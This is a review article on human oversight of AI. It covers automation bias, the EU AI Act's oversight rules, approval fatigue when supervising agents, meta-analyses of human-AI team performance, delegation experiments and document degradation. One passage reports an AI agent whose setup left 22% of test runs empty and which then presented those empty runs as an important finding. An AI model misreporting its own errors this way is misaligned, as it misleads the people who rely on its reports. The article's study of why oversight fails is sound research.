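The software makes 90% fewer errors, but the number the handler misses falls by only 40%. The office is still better off, though it now gets very little from the handler's 33 hours of checking a month. In Lijo's model, a worker checks a reliable AI less because checking is no longer worthwhile, whereas here the same thing happens because the worker's attention drifts.

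These rates are invented, and a real office would have to measure its own. That is difficult when errors are rare, because a handler who finds none for two months may be inattentive or may have had none to find.

### What the EU AI Act demands

The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, suppliers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. As far as appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for anomalies, interpret its output, override it and halt it safely with a stop button or something similar.

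Article 14 also names automation bias, and requires suppliers to enable overseers "to remain aware of the possible tendency" to rely on the system automatically or too much. This is a weak protection, since an overseer who knows about automation bias can still skim the 180th file of the day. The article doesn't set a minimum rate at which overseers must catch errors, or require anyone to measure that rate.

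The strictest provision concerns remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in camera footage. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, though lawmakers can exempt police, border and asylum authorities where they consider this requirement disproportionate. The second check adds little if both people make the same mistake because the photograph is blurred.

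Article 14 doesn't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for a list of high-risk uses that includes hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. The regulation attributes the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up national supervision. The law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) calls the postponement the most consequential of the amendments.

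Systems already in use before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The same regulation no longer requires companies to ensure that their staff, including overseers, understand AI well enough, only to take measures to support that understanding.

Lawmakers in the United States are taking a similar approach. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) writes that human review is quickly becoming the default safeguard for AI in government.

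### Who takes the blame

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) reviews 41 such policies. Some restrict decisions made entirely by machines, some require that officials have discretion to overrule the machine, and others require "meaningful" human involvement. According to Green, the evidence suggests that people can't provide the oversight these policies require. The policies therefore give false reassurance, which makes it easier for agencies to adopt faulty algorithms and for agencies and vendors to avoid responsibility for the harm.

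Green would require the agency to justify using the algorithm at all, and to provide empirical evidence that any human oversight it proposes works. The public would then review this justification through a democratic process, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with approval. The strength of this proposal is that the agency would have to test whether the person overseeing the algorithm catches errors, not just show that someone is present. But good tests take time and money, and the proposal covers only governments, not private insurers.

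When oversight fails, the overseer may take the blame, even if they could barely control the system. Madeleine Elish, who studies the social effects of technology, calls such a person a "moral crumple zone" because they shield the system and the company behind it from blame, as a car's crumple zone shields passengers from the force of a crash. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, for instance, prosecutors charged the safety driver but not the company.

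The same could happen in the claims office. Someone investigating a wrong payment would find the handler's approval on it, and might never look at the other 999 payments the handler had to check that month. The system's instructions can add to the problem. The privacy association IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* points out that if a system causes harm, how closely the overseer followed its instructions will matter. A supplier can easily write an instruction to check every output thoroughly, but a handler with two minutes per file can't follow it.

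### Supervising AI agents

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) extends Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and concludes that "oversight degrades the overseer". Users have to decide whether to allow an agent's next step while trying to get a job done. The agent's plans, actions and long reasoning arrive faster than anyone can read them. After enough permission requests, users stop paying close attention to what they approve, which is known as approval fatigue. Experienced programmers also take shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will do what its plan describes.

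Mitchell and colleagues then describe a feedback loop that the plants Bainbridge wrote about didn't have. Developers train and evaluate AI systems partly on how users react to them. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training may favour confident summaries and oversimplified plans, which make the next user less careful.

They describe this loop as potential and don't measure it. Some of their evidence that using AI weakens the abilities needed for oversight is also indirect. It includes users' own accounts and a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, which is a different activity from supervising an agent.

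They propose six groups of remedies:

- strategic friction, such as having users record their own view before they see the agent's
- decision design, which lets the agent act freely within set limits and saves the user's attention for decisions that need judgement
- behavioural monitoring, such as checking whether reviews get shorter while approval rates stay the same, or planting known errors to see whether reviewers catch them
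- training, including regular practice at doing the task without AI
- workload and scheduling, with enforced breaks and rotation between tasks
- role design, so that reviewers have the right expertise, don't benefit from approving the output and don't have targets that discourage careful checking

Decision design could help the most with rare errors. Suppose the claims office could tell in advance that 950 of its 1,000 payments were safe, and that all 10 errors were among the other 50. The handler would then check only those 50 files, one in five of which would contain an error, and would have far more time for each file. But this depends on sorting the payments correctly, because nobody would check the 950 for errors.

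Planting errors would let the office measure how many the handler catches, even when real errors are rare. But the measurement would be rough. If a handler catches 12 of 20 planted errors, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 81%. Bainbridge also advised against artificially raising a computer's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting the computer. Telling reviewers soon afterwards which errors were planted might reduce this loss of trust. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that an employer could use the data to judge staff performance.

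Mitchell and colleagues also disagree that the problem will solve itself as users adapt to agents the way they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as a plan unfolds. Nor do they think better explanations will be enough, because users seldom study explanations in detail and an explanation can itself be wrong.

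Their reply to a third objection, that better-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary, is less convincing. They say nobody has demonstrated the advances this would require, and perfect agents aren't realistic. But an agent doesn't have to be perfect for oversight to matter less. In the table above, if the handler stopped checking after the software improved, one error a month would get through, the same number as when the handler carefully checked the older software. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm a single error can do. An agent that can delete a database can do more harm than a program that overpays for spoiled food.

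### The case for keeping people involved

Defenders of oversight can accept most of this criticism and still want a person involved. One reason is contestability, which is people's ability to challenge a decision and have someone reconsider it. A person who hears an appeal can consider circumstances that the software had no field for and depart from a rule that produces an unfair result.

Appeals also avoid much of the problem with rare errors. If 20 customers appeal and the office wrongly refused five of their claims, one appeal in four involves a real error, and each customer will point out what they think went wrong. But customers who receive too much money are unlikely to appeal, and others may not know that they can. So appeals are better at correcting unfair refusals than at catching errors in general.

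Another reason is legal responsibility, since a court can't question or punish a program and someone has to answer for what it does. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum et al., 2026) connects oversight with responsibility as answerability, which roughly means owing others an explanation. That is a good reason to name a responsible person, but that person needn't be the one who clicks "approve". The manager who chose the software and gave the handler two minutes per file had more control over the result, and holding the manager responsible would avoid turning the handler into a moral crumple zone.

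The strongest reason for human supervision is that machines can face situations their designers didn't plan for. If a storm knocks out the local weather station, a program that checks insurance claims against weather records might reject every honest claim in the town, while a claims handler who had seen the news would know why the records were missing. Bainbridge similarly argued that written procedures in industrial plants can't cover every possibility, so operators have to fill the gaps. Operators can't train for unknown faults, but they can practise general problem-solving.

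People don't get that practice by clicking an approval button. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them time on a simulator if that was impractical. The National Academies cite later studies in which periods of manual work kept people more engaged and helped them retain their skills. An insurer could similarly have handlers assess some claims from the original files before they see the software's summary, though this would use up some of the time the software saves.

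## What pooled experiments show about teams and their better member

*AutoAnalysis*, an October 2026 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, is the largest body of evidence that the average human-AI team beats the person alone but not its better member. It pools 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI, meaning systems that produce content such as text or images. A meta-analysis combines many experiments into one estimate and gives more weight to the more precise ones.

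The experiments measured different things, such as accuracy, speed and creative quality, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted each result to Hedges' g, which is the difference between two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations. If claims handlers working alone average 70 right out of 100, with a standard deviation of 10, a g of 0.5 would mean that handlers with the AI average 75.

The teams did better than the person alone by 0.53 (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.61) but worse than their better member, with a difference of −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18). The second figure uses only the 171 results, from 54 experiments, that included a test of the AI alone. The two figures therefore cover different sets of teams, and those 54 experiments may differ from the rest.

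### A review done by AI agents

AI agents did nearly all the work of the 2026 review. Vaccaro and colleagues gave them 1,759 records from two databases and twelve earlier reviews to start with. One agent followed citations in both directions from every paper that qualified, which produced 15,495 records. Another read the titles and abstracts and kept 2,403. A third looked for the full texts, kept 420 papers and recorded the averages, standard deviations and numbers of participants. The agents repeat this cycle on a schedule, so the figures on the project's website will change.

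Vaccaro and colleagues checked 30 papers at each stage, which they call a sanity check rather than a formal test of reliability. Because the pipeline ran on OpenAI models, they also had an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 check 30 papers per stage. It agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions about full papers, where the disagreements arose because it couldn't open the text. It found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes. This is evidence against frequent errors, but a sample of 30 could miss rarer ones. If one paper in twenty contained a copying error, a sample that size would include none of those papers about 21% of the time.

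The agents left out preprints (papers that haven't been peer reviewed), working papers and anything not in English. This probably keeps out some weak studies, but peer review takes months, so the pool is likely to contain few tests of the newest models.

Smaller experiments reported larger gains over the person alone, which could mean that small experiments with disappointing results went unpublished and that the 0.53 is too high. The comparison with the better member showed no clear sign of this problem. Removing eight unusual experiments reduces the team's shortfall in that comparison from 0.35 to 0.20.

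### The same pattern with older AI

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, had already found this pattern in experiments from January 2020 to June 2023. Most of these experiments used AI to classify or predict rather than to generate content.

| | 2024 meta-analysis | 2026 meta-analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments that tested the AI alone | 106 | 54 |
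| Results from those experiments | 370 | 171 |
| Team compared with the person alone | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Team compared with the better member | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

The two sets have few studies in common, which makes their agreement more convincing. The confidence intervals in the last row overlap, so the table isn't good evidence that teams have got worse, and it isn't evidence that they have improved either. Within the 2024 review, teams' average result compared with their better member rose from −0.56 in papers from 2020 to 0.11 in those from 2023, and Vaccaro and colleagues saw possible signs of progress. The generative AI studies don't continue that rise.

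### Which partner is stronger

A team's result depends heavily on which partner does better alone. In the 2024 review, when the person was stronger, teams beat both partners by 0.46 on average. When the AI was stronger, teams did worse than the AI alone by 0.54, but they improved more on the person alone (0.74, compared with 0.40 when the person was stronger). The 2026 review also found larger gains over the person when the AI was stronger.

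These findings are compatible because when the AI is right more often, its advice can help the person more, but the person can also reject more right answers.

Case-by-case records from seven clinical datasets suggest a simpler explanation than that of Vaccaro and colleagues, who favour the view that more skilled people know better when to overrule the AI. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, analysed studies in which clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's and then made a final decision. The team was more accurate than both the clinicians alone and the AI alone in three of the seven datasets, and in all three the clinicians were more accurate than the AI. In the other four, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians.

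Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it, but their own counts point to a different problem. The table combines the counts from the four studies that showed no synergy and compares them with one that did, in which clinicians assessed ulcerative colitis.

| | Four studies without synergy | Ulcerative colitis study |
|---|---|---|
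| Clinician right at first, AI wrong | 1,188 cases | 635 cases |
| Clinician kept the right answer | 86% | 78% |
| Clinician wrong at first, AI right | 2,016 cases | 519 cases |
| Clinician kept the wrong answer | 66% | 66% |

In the four unsuccessful studies, clinicians seldom gave up a right answer because of the AI. They did badly because they kept two-thirds of their wrong answers when the AI was right. The clinicians in the colitis study were no better at telling when the AI was right and when they were. But they were right in most of the disagreements, so keeping their first answer did less harm.

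A general habit of sticking to one's first answer could therefore produce the pattern in the meta-analyses, even if skilled people are no better than others at judging the AI. Seven datasets aren't enough to determine whether it does, especially as three come from one project and most of the studies used simulated AI advice.

### Creation tasks and divided work

The 2024 review also separated decision tasks, in which people choose an option or give a number, from creation tasks, in which they produce something open-ended such as a text. Teams averaged −0.27 against their better member on decision tasks and 0.19 on creation tasks. The creation average comes from 34 results and could be zero (−0.09 to 0.48), but the difference between the two averages was statistically significant.

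The teams' advantage on creation tasks may have little to do with creating things. The teams beat the person by 0.52 and the AI by 1.07 on these tasks, which suggests that the AI was usually the weaker partner, and teams with a weaker AI tended to do well in general. In the 2026 review, people and AI performed about equally on creation tasks, while the AI was well ahead on decisions.

Only three experiments in the 2024 review divided the task between the partners in advance:

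- Physical therapists corrected an AI's analysis of a patient, and the AI then made the assessment. This was right 93% of the time, compared with 75% for the therapists and 87% for the AI.
- A program classified the images on which it expected to do better than a person and passed on the rest. The team scored 84%, the person 67% and the AI 75%.
- People edited summaries that an AI had written. The results scored 5.5 out of 7, below the 5.8 of people working alone.

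Their average of 0.22 is too uncertain to support a conclusion (−0.42 to 0.87). The 2026 review found a clearer link between dividing the work and synergy, with a p-value of 0.031. If dividing the work made no difference, a link at least this strong would appear by chance about 3% of the time. But Vaccaro and colleagues tested many features without correcting for the number of tests. Testing ten irrelevant features gives a 27% chance of finding at least one link that strong.

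All these findings are correlations, because nobody randomly assigned experiments to have a strong AI or a divided task. Researchers who divided a task may have picked one that splits naturally, and the partners might have done well however they shared the work. Vaccaro and colleagues also tested each feature separately, so they can't tell which of several overlapping features matters. They call for controlled experiments to find out.

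### Explanations and feedback

The two reviews differ on whether teams do better when the AI explains its answers. In the 2024 review, explanations made almost no difference. Teams averaged −0.25 against their better member with explanations and −0.21 without, and their gains over the person alone were also nearly equal. In the 2026 review, teams with explanations gained more over the person alone than teams without them (p = 0.002).

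An explanation can increase that gain just by leading people to accept more advice. In the earlier example of 100 claims, the team got 75 right and the handler alone got 70. Suppose explanations led the handler to accept 78 of the AI's 80 right answers and 19 of its 20 wrong ones. The team would then get 79 right, raising its gain over the handler alone from five claims to nine, but the handler would catch only one of the AI's mistakes, down from three.

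Explanations have probably changed too. Older systems often showed which inputs had influenced a prediction, whereas a language model can write an argument containing facts the reader didn't know. The 2026 review also has over five times as many results on gains over the person alone, so it can detect smaller differences. This is another uncorrected correlation, so part of the disagreement may be due to chance.

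Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, think the older experiments gave people too little chance to learn when to trust the AI. They re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 review and found that a typical study had one session of about 30 cases with no practice, and that only ten papers gave any participants outcome feedback.

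Teams averaged 0.30 relative to their better member when participants had both explanations and feedback, and −0.31 when they had explanations but no feedback. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help mainly when people can find out how reliable the AI is.

That is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The 0.30 estimate rests on 24 results, has a 95% interval from −0.18 to 0.48, and can come from at most four papers, because the other six with feedback tested no explanations. The −0.31 estimate is more certain (−0.48 to −0.11). None of the 74 papers directly compared people with and without feedback, so the studies that gave it may have differed in other ways. However, the direction of the result stayed the same when Berger and colleagues controlled for other features one at a time.

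According to the supplement by Berger and colleagues, participants who got feedback were also nearly always told the right answer after every case. Few claims offices could give their staff feedback that often.

*Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2024) tested feedback and explanations directly, with less encouraging results. The study randomly assigned 1,511 people to different combinations of the two and had them predict whether couples from a speed-dating event would want a second date. Feedback made participants give the AI's advice more weight, but neither feedback nor explanations improved their predictions much. However, they saw only 12 couples, which gave them very little chance to learn when the AI was wrong.

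### Whether participants could have known better

Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2025) argue in *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* that many experiments don't give participants enough information to work out the best answer, however well they reason.

In a simplified version of their example, people decide whether to book a flight. They lose the same amount by booking a late flight as by turning down a punctual one. An AI that classifies 80% of late flights and 80% of punctual flights correctly predicts a delay. If half of all flights are late, the chance of a delay is 80% and people should turn the flight down. If only one flight in ten is late, most of the AI's warnings are false alarms, so the chance of a delay is 31% and people should book. Experimenters who don't tell participants how often flights are late therefore can't count either choice as a mistake.

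Hullman and colleagues examined 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions, of which 39 drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only 10 of the 39 gave participants enough information to find the best answer in at least one condition, and only 7 judged participants by the scoring rule used to reward them.

This undermines claims that people in such studies reasoned badly, but it does not undermine the comparison of scores. Hullman and colleagues accept that a randomised experiment can show that one condition led to better decisions than another. The teams in the meta-analyses' experiments therefore did fall short, but their results are weaker evidence about how well people could use an AI in a job they know.

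In the 2024 review, teams averaged −0.23 against their better member whether or not the participants were experts. This doesn't support the expectation that experts would do better because of their background knowledge. An experienced claims handler, for example, has a rough idea of how many claims are valid, whereas someone recruited online for an hour doesn't.

### What an average can tell one team

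In both reviews, more than 90% of the variation in results reflects real differences between experiments rather than chance. This percentage, called I², was 97.7% for synergy in 2024 and 93.8% in 2026. The 2024 review also estimated the standard deviation of these differences at about 1.09, which measures how large they are, as I² does not.

The results vary very widely around the average of −0.23. If the true results follow a bell curve, 95% of them lie between about −2.4 and 1.9, and 42% are above zero. The actual results fit this quite well, as 140 of 315 comparisons of accuracy on decision tasks (44%) favoured the team over its better member. The much narrower confidence interval, from −0.39 to −0.07, applies only to the average.

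Knowing which partner is stronger improves the forecast only slightly. For teams with a stronger AI, the same calculation estimates that about 32% still outperform the AI alone. An insurer whose software is more accurate than its claims handlers should therefore suspect that giving the handlers the final say makes decisions less accurate, but it would have to test its own team to find out.

Such a test needs many cases, because the team's answer differs from the AI's only when the handler overrules it. In the example of 100 claims, the handler rejected 8 right answers and 3 wrong ones. If overruling made no difference on average, a split at least that uneven would occur about 23% of the time. With 400 claims and the same rates, the split would be 32 to 12, and one at least that uneven would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. The insurer would also need to know the right answer to every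 claim, which might mean paying someone to investigate them again.

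## Experiments on dividing and coordinating tasks

In the 2026 meta-analysis, teams that divided the work were more likely to show synergy, but nobody had assigned the division at random. Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2022), in *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration*, came closer to a proper test by having people and an AI classify the same images and varying which of the two could pass an image to the other. The team beat the AI working alone only when the AI decided which images to pass.

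### Passing images back and forth

The task used 100 photographs of animals and everyday objects. For each photograph, participants chose from ten labels, each illustrated with 13 example pictures. The AI was GoogLeNet Inception v3, an image classifier that gives each label a score that can be read as the chance that the label is right. Participants came from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and earned 50 cents plus 5 cents for each correct answer.

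The first study randomly assigned 449 people to three groups. One group worked alone. People in another could press a button to hand an image to the AI. They knew the AI's overall accuracy but never saw its answers, and they earned the same for its correct answers as for their own.

The last group also classified all 100 images without help. Fügener and colleagues then calculated what would have happened if the AI had classified the images for which its confidence was fairly high and used the person's answer for the rest. In this calculation, the AI used the person's answer when its best score for an image was below 0.717, the average accuracy of people working alone.

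| | Images classified correctly |
|---|---|
| Person alone | 71.7% |
| AI alone | 77.0% |
| Person can delegate to AI | 74.0% |
| AI can delegate to person | 87.0% |
| Best possible division | 89.9% |

The last row counts an image as correct if either partner got it right. In principle, either partner could reach that figure by handing the other exactly the images it would get wrong. The AI gained 10 of a possible 13 points, while people gained about 2 of a possible 18, which could be chance (p = 0.12). The AI also benefited from weak partners, since only 3 of the 146 pairs did worse than the AI alone.

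This setting favoured the AI because it had learned from the same image database that the photographs came from. Its confidence scores averaged 0.769, close to its actual accuracy of 77%. Fügener and colleagues therefore ran a later study with lower-resolution images, on which the AI's accuracy fell to 54% and people working alone got 48%. Letting the AI delegate still raised accuracy to about 63%. That figure uses the best cut-off, chosen after the results were known, but delegation with any cut-off below 0.95 was more accurate than either the AI or people working alone.

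The experiment doesn't show whether people would perform as well in a real job arranged this way, because participants classified easy and hard images alike and didn't know that an AI would use only some of their answers. A claims handler who received only the files that the software couldn't process might find the work more interesting, as Fügener and colleagues suggest, or exhausting. They also acknowledge that people lose some control when the AI decides when to ask for help.

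### Why people delegated badly

The second study tested three explanations for the poor delegation: people might misjudge their own knowledge, might lack a good rule for delegating, or might not want to use the AI. Its 453 participants rated their certainty about each image from 1 to 4. One group delegated as it liked. Another was advised to delegate every image rated below 4, and for a third group the software delegated those images automatically.

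| | Images delegated | Images classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Free choice | 13.1% | 74.8% |
| Rule explained | 34.2% | 76.7% |
| Rule enforced | 33.5% | 77.5% |

Explaining the rule more than doubled delegation but raised accuracy by only two points, which could be due to chance (p = 0.21). Enforcing the rule raised accuracy by 2.7 points (p = 0.048). Even with the rule enforced, the team did not do meaningfully better than the AI alone.

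Fügener and colleagues concluded that the main problem was weak metaknowledge. People consistently delegated the images they felt unsure about, but on hard images their certainty was a poor guide to their accuracy. Average certainty rose with average accuracy on the 59 easier images, but barely changed with it on the 41 that fewer than 70% of people classified correctly. The study's regression predicts an average certainty of 2.8 for an image that 20% of people classify correctly and 2.9 for one that 60% do.

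People did have some sense of their own ability, though. In the free-choice group, the answers they kept were right 43% of the time at certainty level 1, 52% at level 2, 68% at level 3 and 87% at level 4. But these certainty ratings were too coarse for the rule to work well. Participants who followed it kept some wrong answers they felt sure of, and handed over many level-3 images that they would have got right.

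The evidence against the third explanation, reluctance to use the AI, is weaker. Fügener and colleagues point out that people delegated much more once they knew the rule. But people in the enforced group reported higher certainty than the others, possibly to keep the software from taking their images.

In another study, with 289 people, one group saw the correct answer and the AI's answer after every image. Accuracy was 54.4% with this feedback and 53.4% without it, and both groups delegated about 12% of images. The median participant delegated one image in 100.

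These participants would have scored 77%, earned more and done less work if they had delegated everything. Weak metaknowledge explains why a good rule helped so little, but not why so many people hardly delegated. They seem to have been reluctant to delegate, or to have clicked through without much thought. Fügener and colleagues note that accuracy was lower than in their earlier studies, in line with other research on Mechanical Turk during the pandemic.

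### Giving people better information

To delegate a case well, a person has to compare their own chance of getting it right with the AI's. *Human Delegation Behavior in Human-AI Collaboration* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2024) tested whether background information makes this comparison easier. The 240 participants predicted individuals' incomes from details such as occupation, and could hand any case to an AI.

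One group of participants saw information about the data, such as the share of people in an occupation who earn more than $50,000. A second group saw how accurate the AI was for people in that occupation. A third group saw both, and a fourth saw neither. Only the group that saw both did significantly better than the group that saw neither.

People delegated less when given information about the data and more when given information about the AI. Either kind alone may mostly raise people's confidence in either themselves or the AI, and they may need both kinds to tell which of the two is better suited to a particular case. However, with roughly 60 people per group, the study could easily have missed a small benefit from one kind alone.

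A person who delegates a whole document has the different problem of working out what to ask for. In *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026) had 297 people write two business briefs using a language model. For the first brief, half used an interface that prompted them for their message, their reader and the result they wanted, then offered ways to break the task into parts. The other half used an ordinary chat window, which everyone used for the second brief.

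The planning prompts raised the quality of the first brief by 0.09 points on a scale from 1 to 4, or about 0.3 standard deviations. People who had used the prompts also scored 0.07 points higher on their second briefs and gave the AI clearer goals. A language model did the grading, after the researchers removed formatting that had influenced its scores.

People spent 28 minutes on the first brief with the prompts and 16 without, which is a lot of extra time for such a small gain. Both groups took about 11 minutes on the second brief, which suggests using the prompts as short training rather than leaving them on permanently. However, the second brief came straight after the first, so the benefit might not last. People also rated the AI as less helpful when the prompts were on, so an employer who chose an interface by asking staff would probably pick the one that produced worse work.

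### Working at the same time

In all these experiments, one partner finishes a piece of work without having to react to the other's movements. In teams that have to coordinate from moment to moment, an AI that does well alone can be a bad partner.

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll et al., 2019) studied how AI agents work with people in a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks prepare and deliver food in a cramped kitchen. The agents trained by playing with copies of themselves. They became very good at playing with those copies but did badly with people.

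Two copies of an agent trained together can settle on a routine that nobody else knows. If one always leaves the onions on the same counter, the other can learn to wait there, and will be in the way when a human partner carries the onions straight to the pot. Carroll and colleagues got better results with people by training agents alongside a model of human play built from recorded games.

Dell'Acqua, Kogut and Perkowski found a related problem in *Super Mario Meets AI*, where replacing a human teammate with an AI harmed team play. In both cases, testing the AI alone would have been a poor guide to how well it worked with a person. But these game-playing programs couldn't discuss a plan. An agent built on a language model can ask its partner what to do next, so it may avoid some of these coordination failures, though the game results don't show how many.

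### Long handovers

People can also hand agents a long series of tasks without looking at each result. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) measured what happens to a document under those conditions. Their benchmark, DELEGATE-52, covers 52 fields of work, including accounting, crystallography and music notation.

The experiment uses edits that can be undone. In one example, a model splits a charity's accounts into separate files by type of expense. In a new session, it then merges the files back into one list in date order. A perfect model would return the original accounts, so the researchers can count any difference as damage without writing a reference answer. Ten of these round trips make a series of 20 edits.

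The three best models preserved about 75% of the content on average after 20 edits, and all 19 models together averaged about 50%. The last column below shows how often at least one round trip lowered the score by 10 points or more.

| | Score after 2 edits | Score after 20 edits | Series with a large loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 80.9% | 38% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2% | 73.1% | 50% |
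| GPT 5.4 | 94.3% | 71.5% | 55% |

These large losses account for about 80% of the total damage, so the documents degraded unevenly and a short trial would be misleading. In 86% of series, GPT 5.4 had no large loss in the first round trip, but almost half of those series had one later. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 were nearly level after two edits, at 91.5% and 91.1%, but finished at 48.3% and 64.1%. A manager who compared them after only two edits would have had no reason to choose Kimi K2.5.

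The strongest models did most of their damage by introducing errors into content rather than deleting it. Such errors are probably harder to notice than a missing page, and they add to the time spent checking, which earlier calculations showed can use up the time that delegation saves.

The results varied greatly by field. Seventeen of the 19 models could edit Python code without loss, but Python was the only field in which most models reached 98% after 20 edits. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached that level in 11 fields. Scores were also lower on longer documents. After 20 edits, GPT 5.4 scored 91.4% on documents of 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) and 59.9% on documents of 10,000. An office that tested an AI only on short files or code could easily overestimate how much work it could hand over to the AI.

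Giving four of the models tools to read and write files and run code lowered their scores by an average of 6 points, but Laban and colleagues used a basic setup and call for tests of more sophisticated ones. The benchmark also doesn't involve a human user, who would notice some of the damage and would rarely ask for ten changes and then have each one reversed. The 25% therefore estimates the damage unchecked delegation can do on demanding edits, but doesn't reliably indicate how much damage reaches a finished document in a normal office.

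It also no longer describes the best AI. OpenAI's models went from 14.7% on this test with GPT 4o to 71.5% with GPT 5.4 over 16 months, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both released stronger models since. Those models probably do less damage, but finding out how much less would require running the long test.

### When a division of work goes out of date

Improvements in AI are a problem for anyone who has carefully divided a job between people and software. The research group Epoch AI encountered this when it tested whether six models could do its staff's work, using 11 tasks that ranged from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch had planned to include a basic charting task, but removed it because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart at the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that step in its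 daily work.

The models still could not do the remaining tasks. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the two best-performing models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements that Epoch would apply to an employee's work. Epoch would have rejected or revised every result. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then reported these empty runs as an important finding about the tested models.

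A few weeks later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that still none of the six models it tested, including those two newer ones, met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. The rise from Fable 5.1's 65% is only a rough measure of progress, because the two tests may differ in their tasks and grading.

Hong also found that models preferred their own output to better work by people, so Fügener and colleagues' best result may not extend to such systems. Their image classifier delegated well because its scores showed where it was likely to be wrong. An agent that can't recognise better human work is unlikely to delegate when it should.

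AI has progressed faster on paid freelance projects. Jones (2025) reported in *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds* that the best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of these projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 on the same benchmark, the Remote Labor Index. Dan Hendrycks, who directs one of the organisations behind it, told Jones that people and AI together would outperform either alone, but that using AI alone would eventually be more efficient, as happened in chess.

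An outdated division of work is easy to miss because the team's results may still be improving. Suppose a claims office receives 60 small claims and 40 large ones. The software is right on 90% of small claims and 70% of large ones, and the handler is right on 80% and 85%. If the software takes the small claims and the handler takes the large ones, the team gets 54 + 34 = 88 right. This is synergy, because either partner alone would get 82 right.

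A new version of the software is then right on 95% of small claims and 90% of large ones. With the same division, the office gets 57 + 34 = 91 right, its best result so far, but the software alone would now get 57 + 36 = 93. The office couldn't tell this from its records, because the software never handles large claims. It would have to run each new version on some of the handler's claims, without acting on the software's answers, and compare them with the handler's.

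## Experiments on accepting and rejecting AI advice

Doctors who have been taught to evaluate AI critically still do much worse when its suggestions contain mistakes. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues showed this in 2025 in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six patients from written case descriptions. They could choose to look at ChatGPT's recommendations alongside their usual reference sources.

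Half the doctors got GPT-4o's six recommendations unaltered, and the other half got them after the researchers had put errors into three. Graders who didn't know which group each doctor was in scored both the reasoning and the diagnosis. The first group averaged 84.9% and the second 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The doctors' first choice of diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

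Half of the altered group's recommendations were still sound, so these averages understate the effect of a single bad one. If the two groups did equally well on the three untouched cases, the errors lowered scores on the other three by about 28 points. The true figure would be smaller if doctors who noticed an error also began to distrust good recommendations. But NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the loss among those who read a bad recommendation may have been larger.

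### A warning light

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, June 2026) reported a partial remedy. Its trial of 72 AI-trained doctors again used six vignettes with errors in three of the recommendations, which this time came from ChatGPT-5.1. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and an accuracy rating for each recommendation, shown as a number and a traffic light. The second group scored 7.6 points higher (1.4 to 13.9).

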